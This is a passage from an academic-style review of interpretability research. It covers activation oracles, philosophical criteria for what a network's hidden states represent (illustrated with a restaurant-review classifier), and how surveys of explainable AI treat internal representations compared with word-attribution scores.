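Newer methods skip the list of features and have a language model describe the hidden state directly. An activation oracle, as described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder i, the program adds a rescaled copy of the hidden state v(i) under investigation to the oracle's own state h(i):

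h′(i) = h(i) + c × v(i)

The oracle then generates an answer as usual. Its training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words before or after the word whose state it receives. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the approach to networks that generate images.

An oracle's answer can be fluent but wrong, so researchers test oracles on cases where they know the answer. In the evaluation tasks in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle must report information that is absent from the input text, so it can't succeed just by recovering the words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses fill-in-the-blank sentences that require an unstated intermediate idea, and checks whether the description of the hidden state includes that idea. For example, to complete "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", a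 model might first identify Texas. The paper compares its method with Oracle Lens, which can also turn a description back into directions and use them to rebuild the hidden state. If the rebuilt state is far from the original, the description has left something out.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer comes with no indication of confidence. One partial remedy is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if it recurs often enough. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. A hidden state can contain a concept that the oracle doesn't report, so a missing answer is not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

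An oracle is also a kind of probe, one that outputs sentences, so it too may report information the classifier doesn't use. Given the hidden state at "refund" from a review classifier, it might output "a dissatisfied customer wants money back". The oracle may have recovered the word and described what people usually mean by it, while the classifier relies only on how often "refund" appeared with one-star ratings. To test whether the classifier uses what the oracle describes, a researcher would have to change that part of the hidden state and see whether the classifier's decision changes too.

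## What it takes for an internal state to represent something

If changing part of a hidden state changes the decision, the network uses something in that part, but the change alone does not show what. Philosophers have long debated what makes a state of the brain stand for one thing and not another. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that many of them accept and turns them into tests for language networks. On her account, a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it meets three criteria:

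- Information: the states carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. To show why they are needed, she describes a BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might suggest that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb, but nobody can check this without first deciding what it would mean for BERT to do so.

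### Testing for information, use and error

Harding tests for information with a probe. The amount of information that hidden states h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose half of all reviews name a cuisine, so that the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on new reviews then shows that the states carry at least about 0.7 bits. A failed probe leaves the question open, because a better one might succeed.

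Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers process the hidden state. As a proxy, Harding uses all the successful probes of a kind that those layers could plausibly compute. If the layers are linear, for example, only linear probes qualify. Her ideal intervention, called "ablate", makes every one of these probes less certain about the property, while leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. The probability a probe assigns to a review naming a cuisine might fall from 95% to 60%, which raises the probe's uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. If the network's output gets worse after this intervention, the network was using the information.

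The requirement about other properties guards against false positives. Suppose BERT is filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information that "man" is singular and "children" plural, and BERT then gives the two verbs about the same probability. This doesn't prove that BERT used grammatical number, because the change might also have scrambled the information about how the words of the sentence depend on one another, which could have caused the failure by itself.

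Harding finds that the method of Elazar and colleagues, which removes one probe direction after another, does not guarantee this protection. The method makes linear probes as uncertain as possible, although any increase in uncertainty would be enough, and it can disturb probes for other properties whose directions overlap with the removed ones. She still accepts its results as coarse evidence.

A "correct" intervention tests for misrepresentation by moving the probes' predictions towards the true value, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves, the state had misrepresented the property. In the grammar example, the researcher would push the state at "waltzes" towards "noun" and check whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. Activation patching, which copies in a state from another sentence, is not an adequate substitute because it relies on the copied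 state being correct.

No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and comparing the results with those of random changes of the same size. Whether a state represents a property then becomes a matter of degree, which she considers an advantage of her account.

### Four candidates for one hidden unit

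Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews has a hidden unit that is either on or off. The unit is on for "best Mexican in town" and feeds directly into the output layer, where it adds 1 to the positive score. The word "best" adds another 1 through a different unit. The first unit might represent the word "Mexican", a cuisine, a nationality (of food or of people), or anything that raises the positive score.

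The information a unit carries may not be enough to tell whether it represents the word "Mexican" or the cuisine. If every review comes from a town with only Mexican restaurants, a probe for the word and a probe for cuisines will do equally well. Switching the unit off lowers the score for "best Mexican in town" from 2 to 1, which makes the output worse for a favourable review, but this would happen whichever of the two the unit represents.

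The researcher also can't keep the other properties constant. The unit has only two values, so any change that affects a cuisine probe reading this unit also affects a nationality probe reading it. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents.

Texts that separate the properties are more helpful. The following table shows when the unit should be on under each candidate:

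| Text | The word "Mexican" | A cuisine | A nationality | Anything that raises the positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was a Mexican standoff" | On | Off | Off | Either |
| "We ordered Tex-Mex" | Off | On | Off | Either |
| "Our waiter was Canadian" | Off | Off | On | Either |
| "The tables were spotless" | Off | Off | Off | On |

"Either" appears three times in the last column because the unit raises the score whenever it is on. Only a text whose words raise the score through other units, as "spotless" presumably does, can count against this candidate. In practice, each row would need more than one text, because a unit that is on for "Tex-Mex" but off for "Cantonese" and "Ethiopian" might represent Mexican-style food rather than cuisines in general.

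Interventions can also separate the candidates if the network has more layers between the unit and the output. Later layers might combine the unit with other words, so that "authentic" counts as stronger praise when the review names a cuisine. Switching the unit on in a review that names none would then show what the later layers treat it as:

| Candidate | Result that would support it | What an error would look like |
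|---|---|---|
| The word "Mexican" | The unit stays on when the researcher blocks all information from neighbouring words | The unit is on for "Mexico City" |
| A cuisine | Switching the unit on strengthens "authentic" but has no effect on words about staff | The unit is on for "Our Mexican waiter ignored us" |
| A nationality | Switching the unit on changes the effect of words about both food and staff | The unit is on for "It was a Mexican standoff" |
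| Anything that raises the positive score | Switching the unit on adds the same amount to every review | The unit is off for "The tables were spotless" |

Each result could have another explanation. For example, a unit for cuisines might also stay on when "Mexican" stands alone, because the word usually refers to food in restaurant reviews. If the unit turned off, that would count against the idea that it represents the word.

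The fourth candidate is the weakest account of what the unit represents. The unit could be wrong only by staying off, because whenever it is on, it adds to the score and so makes its own content true. It would be more sensible to say that the unit represents the writer's praise, since it could then be wrong whether it is on or off.

Even a clear improvement in the output does not show that the unit was wrong. Suppose that in the original network, "ignored" and "worst" each subtract 0.5. "Our Mexican waiter ignored us" and "The worst Mexican in town" then both score 0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels both positive. Switching the unit off lowers both scores to −0.5 and corrects both labels.

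If the unit represents a cuisine, it is wrong only in the review that mentions the waiter. The other review names a cuisine, so the unit is right there, and the fault lies in the output layer, which counts any cuisine as praise. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, call this kind of fault misuse. Harding's test can tell the two faults apart, but only after the researcher has chosen a candidate for what the unit represents, because that choice determines which value of the unit is correct.

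### The disjunction problem

These all count as errors only if the unit represents something narrower than the full set of texts that activate it. Someone could object that the unit represents "a cuisine or the nationality of a waiter" and is right about both reviews. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1987, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. In its version of his example, a horse in poor light triggers a brain state that dogs normally trigger. The problem is to explain why we should say the state misrepresents the horse as a dog, rather than correctly represents it as "a dog, or a horse in poor light".

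Correlation can't justify the narrower answer, because the state correlates better with the broader property. A researcher can make the match perfect by extending the list of alternatives to cover every case in which the state occurs. A similar problem arises along the causal path from the dog to the brain, since the light that the dog reflects and the image on the retina also precede the brain state. When a classifier reads a review, the food, the word for it and the token all precede the unit's activity.

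However, if the unit represents the broader property, its state can never be wrong, because that description covers every case by construction. Errors in the state then can't explain the classifier's mistakes. We can explain the wrong label on the complaint about the waiter if the unit represents cuisines, because it then responded as if the reviewer had named one.

The task can provide a reason to prefer the narrower property. Baker and colleagues use the example of a brain area that responds to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If it responds equally to both, its activity carries information about "faces or face-like objects". But if its job is to help identify people, its response to an outlet is a failure. For the restaurant unit, a researcher could check the labelled reviews. If reviewers who name a cuisine tend to be satisfied, while mentions of a waiter's nationality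 are unrelated to satisfaction, the unit's response to waiters does not help the classifier and can reasonably be called an error. If both kinds of mention predicted satisfaction equally well, the broader content would be more plausible.

This solution depends on how the researcher describes the task, which may have several reasonable descriptions. For example, certain cells in a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and control how the frog catches prey. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known this for decades but still debate whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects". If the cells respond to a pellet rolled past the frog, the response is an error under the first description but not the second.

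### Training history and function

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a hidden unit, from its content, such as a cuisine. A theory of content is supposed to explain what connects the two.

One group of theories, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, ties content to function. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because of how it helped the system or its ancestors. For a classifier, the closest equivalent to evolution is training, so on these theories, what a unit represents depends on which property made it useful on the training reviews. If the unit lowered the loss because reviewers who named a cuisine were satisfied, it represents cuisines, and its response to the waiter is a side effect.

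A famous objection to the classical theory comes from Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has the same brain states as the original but no history, so on the classical theory those states represent nothing. Landau and Keren report Nicholas Shea's reply that the states can acquire content once Swampman interacts with the world and learns from the results. Shea's version of the theory suits neural networks better because it allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution.

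According to a theory based on function, the identical classifiers from the two review sites can represent different things when they process "sponsored", because their training histories differ. A researcher who accepts such a theory must therefore examine the training data.

For many classifiers, it is also unclear which stage of training determines what a unit represents. A unit might have formed during pretraining because nationalities help to predict the next noun, then been retained during fine-tuning because cuisines help to predict satisfaction. Harding raises this problem but does not resolve it. Also, if all the reviews came from the town with only Mexican restaurants, fine-tuning could not have favoured cuisines over the word "Mexican", since both would have lowered the loss equally.

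### Structural correspondence

Other theories hold that a set of states represents a domain when the relations among the states match the relations among the things in the domain, as distances on a map match distances in a city. A unit with two values has almost no structure to compare, so a researcher would have to look at the hidden states for many words, such as "Mexican", "Thai" and "Lebanese", and check whether the distances between them match the similarity of the cuisines or the proximity of the countries. Neighbouring countries often have similar food, so pairs of neighbours whose food differs would best show which of the two the distances match.

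*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on structure of this kind. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name new codes from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the names systematically, so that each code had a different name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model did as well as before, at 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

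The model had apparently learned how the colours relate to one another, since it could not have memorized the altered pairs. But the result also suggests a weakness in the theory, because the same structure fitted both ways of assigning codes to colours and so did not by itself determine which colour a code stood for.

Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models' hidden states are converging on the structure of reality. Its main evidence is that different models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar. Landau and Keren argue that this agreement can't show what a state represents, or how a correct state differs from an error. They also cite a 2026 study in which many of the reported similarities between models disappeared after correcting for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

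### Causal role in an abstract model

A third answer starts from a simple model of the computation and asks which part of the network plays which role in it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. An abstract model for the task has two intermediate variables:

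B1 = 1 if objects 1 and 2 are the same, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if objects 3 and 4 are the same, otherwise 0

answer = "yes" if B1 = B2, otherwise "no"

B2 represents whether the second pair matches because the objects in that pair determine its value and the answer depends on it. If someone sets B2 to 0 while both objects are smiling faces, B2 and the answer are both wrong. A network implements the model if researchers can map its hidden states onto the variables so that interventions on the states have the effects the model predicts. In one trained network, researchers found no group of hidden units that matched B1 or B2, but they found a match after rotating the space of hidden states, which means the network represented the variables along directions in that space rather than in individual units.

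For the restaurant classifier, the abstract model might have one variable that adds 1 to the score when the review names a cuisine. A researcher could copy the relevant part of the hidden state from "We ordered Thai" into "We ordered soup" and check whether the score rises by 1, then do the reverse and check whether it falls by 1.

The disjunction problem also arises here. If the unit also responds to Mexican waiters, a model with the variable "names a cuisine or the nationality of a waiter" fits the network better than one with "names a cuisine". Because the fit is perfect, none of the unit's responses count as errors. Geiger and colleagues conclude that for intermediate states, misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring a model that may fit less exactly. They give possible reasons for this preference, including that the simpler model may predict new cases better, and that the larger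 system may treat the exceptions as errors and tend to correct them. Further training on labelled reviews could test for such correction. If it makes the unit stop responding to waiters but keep responding to cuisines, that supports "cuisine".

This approach is too permissive if it allows any mapping. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others (2025) showing that, under mild conditions, any network can count as implementing any algorithm for its task if the mapping is complicated enough. The same classifier would then have a variable for cuisines, one for nationalities, or neither, depending on which mapping the researcher chooses. Many researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues do not require this, but they argue that a mapping explains more if it also predicts what the network does with new inputs. In the restaurant example,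 a mapping that the researcher found using "Mexican" and "Thai" should also work for "Lebanese".

### Which disagreements would change an experiment

Yetman considers four conditions jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He leaves out misrepresentation, which Harding includes partly to explain failures. Yetman's counterexample is a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost.

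These cases show that a representation's accuracy does not determine whether using it succeeds. They do not show that a representation can be incapable of error, since the faulty map is wrong about most streets. The disagreement would still affect an experiment. A researcher who followed Yetman could stop after showing that the restaurant unit carries information and robustly affects the score, while one who followed Harding would also need to examine cases like the Mexican waiter and test what happens after the unit is corrected. Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent. Cases in which the unit might be wrong are among the most useful for deciding whether it represents "cuisine" or "nationality".

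Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto helps with any trip through the city. To address this, a researcher could train a new output layer to predict prices from the same hidden states and check whether the unit plays a cuisine-related role in that task too. This test would add little for a classifier that will only be used to sort reviews.

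Baker and colleagues do not choose a single definition. They sort existing ones into three levels:

| Level | What counts as a representation | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Any state that carries information about something | Any successful probe |
| Usable | A state with information that is relevant to a goal, in a format the system could use, or both | Often a linear probe |
| Used | A state that actually affects later processing or behaviour | Usually an intervention |

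Only the second and third levels allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits different research. When they informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, some said they thought of representations at a higher level than the one they used in publications, and nobody reported the opposite.

Suppose a linear probe can predict the cuisine from a hidden state, but changing the state has no effect on the classifier. Two researchers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether to call the state a representation, and no further experiment on the classifier would settle their disagreement. The choice of level matters only before testing, when it determines which test to run. The debate over whether representations really exist or are just a useful way to describe a network need not change any test either.

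Some researchers have tried to do without representations. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple reactions to sensor readings and argued that intelligence did not require an internal model of the world. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that these robots had as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that Brooks had actually rejected central control. One robot, Toto, built a map and kept track of its position on it. A dispute about central control is no reason to test the restaurant unit differently, because a text classifier has no central planner.

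Testing whether language models are giant look-up tables, which retrieve stored responses to familiar inputs, requires a different experiment. Yetman discusses a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When its developers withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, 99.98% of its moves on ordinary test games were still legal, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized sequences. A similar test for the restaurant classifier would withhold every review that mentions Ethiopian or Lebanese food from fine-tuning, then check whether the unit responds to those words and affects the score as it does for "Mexican". Yetman treats such generalization as strong evidence against a look-up table, but not as conclusive proof of representation. The unit could pass by responding to nationalities, so the test should also include "Tex-Mex" and the Canadian waiter.

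## How surveys of explainable AI treat internal representations

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Some surveys of the field deal mainly with word scores and others mainly with hidden states. Few describe how the two should connect, often because of what they count as an explanation.

### Traces and data structures

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of explanation for a deep network. An explanation of processing shows why a particular input leads to a particular output, and an explanation of representation shows what information the network contains. The paper compares the first to a program's execution trace and the second to a description of the program's data structures. An attribution score for "refund" explains processing, while a finding that the hidden state at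 "refund" stands for a complaint would explain representation. A third class is networks built to explain themselves, for example by adding a sentence with "because" to each decision.

Researchers study representations partly because a network has fewer of them than it has operations. The image classifier ResNet performs about ten billion operations on each picture but passes its data through only about 100 layers. Researchers examine whole layers, single units, or directions such as those that TCAV uses. They often test a layer by reusing its output for a new task. In one study, a layer from a network trained on pictures of objects also worked well for telling bird species apart. Like a probe, this test does not show what the original network does with the information.

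Gilpin and colleagues say that representation has attracted much less work than the other two classes, largely because such explanations are difficult to evaluate. Their table shows only a slight difference, with three kinds of method under representation and four under each of the others, so the claim seems to be an impression of the literature rather than a count.

### Two surveys of language research

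*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) focuses on hidden states. Older language systems often relied on properties that people had defined, such as parts of speech, and in theory anyone could look up how much weight a system gave to each. Much of the research it reviews tests, usually by training probes, whether neural networks capture the same properties without being given them.

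The surveys warn that a network may not use the information a probe finds. In one study of machine translation, a classifier correctly predicted tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. The surveys list the weak connection between probing tasks and the network's original task as an open problem.

Belinkov and Glass devote only a short section to explaining individual predictions. They write that methods that do this by pointing to parts of the input "do not shed much light on the internal computations" of the network. This is the most direct statement of the problem in any of the surveys discussed here. They also complain that language research has plenty of work on hidden states but relatively little on explaining predictions, which is the reverse of Gilpin and colleagues' complaint.

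*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) takes the perspective of an end user who wants to understand how a model arrived at its result. It reviews 50 papers from the main language-processing conferences of the previous seven years. Of these, 46 explained individual predictions, and 29 relied on the importance of features, usually words. Only two used feature importance to explain a model as a whole, the approach closest to a keyword list.

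These numbers are a limited guide to the field because Danilevsky and colleagues deliberately left out work that aims at a general understanding of a model's behaviour, which excluded most studies of hidden states from their count.

Danilevsky and colleagues nevertheless offer a useful idea, predictive process coverage, which is the part of the process from input to output that an explanation describes. They illustrate it with systems that solve mathematical word problems. One system shows the operations that lead to the answer but not how it derived them from the text. Another covers more of the process by adding a written account of the reasoning. Danilevsky and colleagues observe that many explanations cover only part of the process and leave the user to fill in the rest. Word scores are an extreme case, since they connect the input to the output and describe nothing in between, but the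 survey does not apply the idea to them.

### Hidden states under other headings

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) covers both kinds of research in one table. The rows show what an explanation communicates, from highlighted words to general rules, and the columns show what information a method needs, from the model's outputs alone to full access to its parameters.

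Madsen and colleagues have no separate row for hidden states. They list probes under "linguistic information", a causal test of concepts under "concepts", and a method that describes single neurons by logical combinations of words under "rules". They also mention a category called "intermediate representations", which they omit, but they use the term for something else. Their example is a network designed to produce a readable plan for answering a question, such as find-max-num(filter(find())). A reader who searched the survey for that phrase could easily conclude, wrongly, that it doesn't cover hidden states.

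Keyword lists fit the table poorly too. They are class explanations, Madsen and colleagues' term for explanations that summarize a model with regard to one class, but the table's only entry of this kind is "concepts". Madsen and colleagues say class explanations deserve more attention and suggest combining word scores from many texts to describe a model's vocabulary, as Arras and colleagues had already done for newsgroup topics in 2016.

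Madsen and colleagues note that describing neurons by rules relates words to a neuron's activation without showing how much the neuron affects the output. Belinkov and Glass make a similar criticism of probes. The survey by Madsen and colleagues implies, but does not state, that this is a general problem for their field.

### Surveys that choose one side

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) review over 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI*, focusing on the inside of networks. They sort methods by the part of the network each explains: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (their term for hidden states considered as a whole). They call input attribution valuable but place it outside their scope.

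Räuker and colleagues also list hazards that can mislead researchers, such as frivolous neurons, which a network could lose without performing worse. If a unit in a review classifier responded to every complaint about refunds but was frivolous, an accurate description of it could still explain nothing about the classifier's decisions. They consider current interpretability research largely unproductive and ask for benchmarks and for tools that help engineers find and fix faults.

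By contrast, Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey defines attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction among its features. They exclude mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by finding the mechanisms inside it, and describe concept methods such as TCAV as a complementary research programme.

Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, looked for work that links internal representations to concepts people understand. They found only nine papers, eight of which used images and one electronic health records. Seven worked directly with internal representations, and the other two started from attribution. The number is low partly because the search required the word "understandable" to appear within three words before "concept", which would have excluded a paper about "interpretable directions".

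The surveys' main finding is that the papers leave unclear whether an explanation is meant to help people understand the model or to give them something they can act on where the model is in use. One of the papers found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball when a network recognized pictures of basketball. This helps a developer understand the network, but it is a poor answer for someone who wants to know what makes a game basketball. Similarly, a shop manager might read "refund" at the top of a keyword list as a fact about unhappy customers, although the list describes a classifier.

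| Survey | What it mainly treats as an explanation | Where hidden states fall | Does it state the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | An account of processing or of representation | A separate class | Partly: it reports a shortage of work |
| Belinkov and Glass | An analysis of what the network captures, or a reason for a prediction | The main subject | Yes |
| Danilevsky and colleagues | A justification of a result for an end user | Mostly out of scope | Implied |
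| Madsen and colleagues | Anything that presents the model in terms people understand | Spread over several categories | Implied |
| Räuker and colleagues | A description of the network's computations in terms people understand | The main subject | Implied |
| Holmberg and colleagues | Something that one person explains to another | The main subject | Partly: it says the goal is unclear |
| Sarpong and Commey | Attribution, as one narrow kind of explanation | Out of scope | No: it treats the division as a boundary |

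In a position paper, Williams and colleagues state the problem more precisely than any survey in the table. They take three open problems from a 2025 review of mechanistic interpretability by Lee Sharkey and others: how to divide a network into meaningful parts, which features it uses, and how to detect deception from its internal states. In discussing the second, they ask what determines the content of a representation, which theories of content try to explain. They also complain that researchers use "feature" for both the vehicle and the content of a representation, so a "refund feature" could mean a direction in the hidden states or the presence of refunds in the text.

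### Is anything missing?

One reply is that attribution methods were never meant to describe internal representations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for treating models as black-box functions. They saw this as an advantage because the same kind of explanation then works for any model, which makes models easier to compare. LIME, the method they review, is meant to work without looking inside the model, so it would be unfair to fault it for not describing hidden states.

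The reply successfully defends the methods, but it is less convincing about how people present them. Danilevsky and colleagues have in mind users who want to know how a model arrives at its result, and the answer these users most often received was feature importance. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand. A list of keywords that readers take for a list of concepts could become such a description, even if every score is correct.

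Another reply is that mechanistic work already supplies what attribution leaves out. A developer can use word scores to find the influential words, then use probes and interventions to study the hidden states at those words. This approach has worked well for some classifiers. The best example is the recurrent networks studied by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who followed individual words into the hidden state and from there to the decision.

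The surveys support this reply only in part. They show that researchers have many methods for studying a network's internal representations. But Räuker and colleagues doubt that much of this research has been useful, none of the nine papers in Holmberg and colleagues' review concerns text, and Williams and colleagues treat what determines a representation's content as an open question. Little work seems to establish what a text classifier's hidden states represent at its keywords.

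### Do users only need a reason?

One simple explanation for the scarcity is that most people affected by a classifier want a reason for its decision, not a theory of the network. Madsen and colleagues call accountability perhaps the core motivation for interpretability. They cite the computer scientist Tim Miller, who drew on social science to argue that a good explanation selects one or two causes from many. A highlighted word gives people this kind of explanation. Danilevsky and colleagues also note that explaining more of the prediction process does not help every audience equally.

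Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, who form hypotheses and test them by experiment. This distinction would explain why there are two kinds of research, but not why researchers who study neural networks have so seldom examined the internal representations behind keywords, since many of them are theorists.

There is also little evidence about what users need. Only nine of the 50 papers in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey asked people to evaluate the explanations, and Holmberg and colleagues found few user studies even for everyday subjects, where participants would have been easy to recruit. The 46 papers that explained individual predictions are not evidence of what users need, because Danilevsky and colleagues selected papers with that purpose.

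### Separate research communities

The surveys offer good evidence that the research communities are separate. Danilevsky and colleagues write that theirs is, as far as they know, the first XAI survey devoted to language, and they do not cite Belinkov and Glass's survey. Both surveys review neural language processing, but one community uses the term "explanation" and the other "analysis". Of the nine papers that Holmberg and colleagues reviewed, six mention concept activation vectors, one mentions LIME and none mentions SHAP, although LIME and SHAP are among the best-known attribution methods.

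The separation persists in 2026. Sarpong and Commey compare their survey with ten earlier ones on eight points, none of which concerns hidden states. They give Gilpin and colleagues' survey partial credit for covering three families of attribution methods, but no credit for its separate treatment of representation, because the comparison has no column for it.

Gilpin and colleagues had already called the different approaches "siloed" in 2018 and asked for methods that combine them. Some techniques do combine them. Räuker and colleagues describe researchers who calculate attribution scores for internal neurons instead of input words, sometimes to search for where a language model stores certain facts. One method in Holmberg and colleagues' review cuts images into segments, groups the segments by their internal representations, and calculates how important each group is. The same procedure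 could be applied to text by grouping the occurrences of "great" by their hidden states, so that the word gets separate scores in "great service" and "a great deal of trouble".

The separation of the two literatures therefore only partly explains why such combinations are rare. Madsen and colleagues knew both literatures and put them in the same table, but they did not ask how a word's score relates to what the network represents at that word.

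### Measures that favour word scores

Researchers may also prefer word scores because they are easier to evaluate than explanations of internal representations. A researcher can test a word's score by deleting the word and measuring the change in the output. For explanations of representations, Gilpin and colleagues say that user studies are not always suitable and that tests which add or remove representations are hard to carry out.

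This is a weak explanation of how word scores became popular, because they spread before most researchers measured their quality at all. In Danilevsky and colleagues' survey, 32 of the 50 papers had either no standard evaluation or only an informal one, such as a discussion of whether some examples looked sensible. Danilevsky and colleagues attribute the popularity of highlights to how easily different kinds of users can understand them.

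Evaluation may now do more to maintain the gap. The common faithfulness measures use only a model's outputs, so a method doesn't score higher for correctly describing a hidden state. Gilpin and colleagues' own standard has a similar effect, because it treats an explanation as more complete if it lets people anticipate a system's behaviour in more situations. Under that standard and the one Jacovi and colleagues use, a false belief about whether "good" and "great" share a hidden unit doesn't count against an explanation.

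### Known answers about hidden states

Research on attribution has gone ahead even though nobody has a list of correct word scores to compare its results with. Madsen and colleagues argue that such a list is impossible in principle, because people who could write down the correct explanation would not need a method to find it. Nobody has a list of what the hidden states of BERT represent either, but since attribution research continued without correct answers, their absence alone should not stop research on internal representations.

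Researchers can sometimes test both word scores and concept directions in cases where they know the right answer. Bastings and colleagues tested word scores by planting tokens that determined the label. Gilpin and colleagues describe a comparable test of concept activation vectors. Researchers printed class names on training pictures, made the names match the pictures more often in some versions of the dataset than in others, and trained a network on each version. They used the networks' performance to tell which ones relied on the printed text, then checked whether the concept direction for text was more active in those networks.

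This test shows whether a network relies on the text in the pictures, but not whether it represents that text as a word, a set of shapes, or a sign of the class. Researchers can agree on what would make a word score correct by specifying the question and the baseline, but they dispute what would make an account of a representation correct.

This difference fits the surveys better than a shortage of answers does, and it helps explain the evaluation problem that Gilpin and colleagues report. Williams and colleagues describe how it affects work with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the researcher's settings, which is known as feature splitting. One run might produce a single feature for complaints, while another might produce separate features for late deliveries, damaged goods and refused refunds. Researchers have no principled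 way to decide which set is right.

Many of them treat this as a fault in the method because they assume the network has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. In biology, a cell and the organ it belongs to are both real parts of the body, and scientists study whichever suits their purpose. On their view, "complaint" and "refused refund" could both be good descriptions of the same hidden state, the first for predicting how the classifier will treat new kinds of complaint and the second for correcting how it treats refunds. A benchmark that accepted only one description would then reject a correct explanation.
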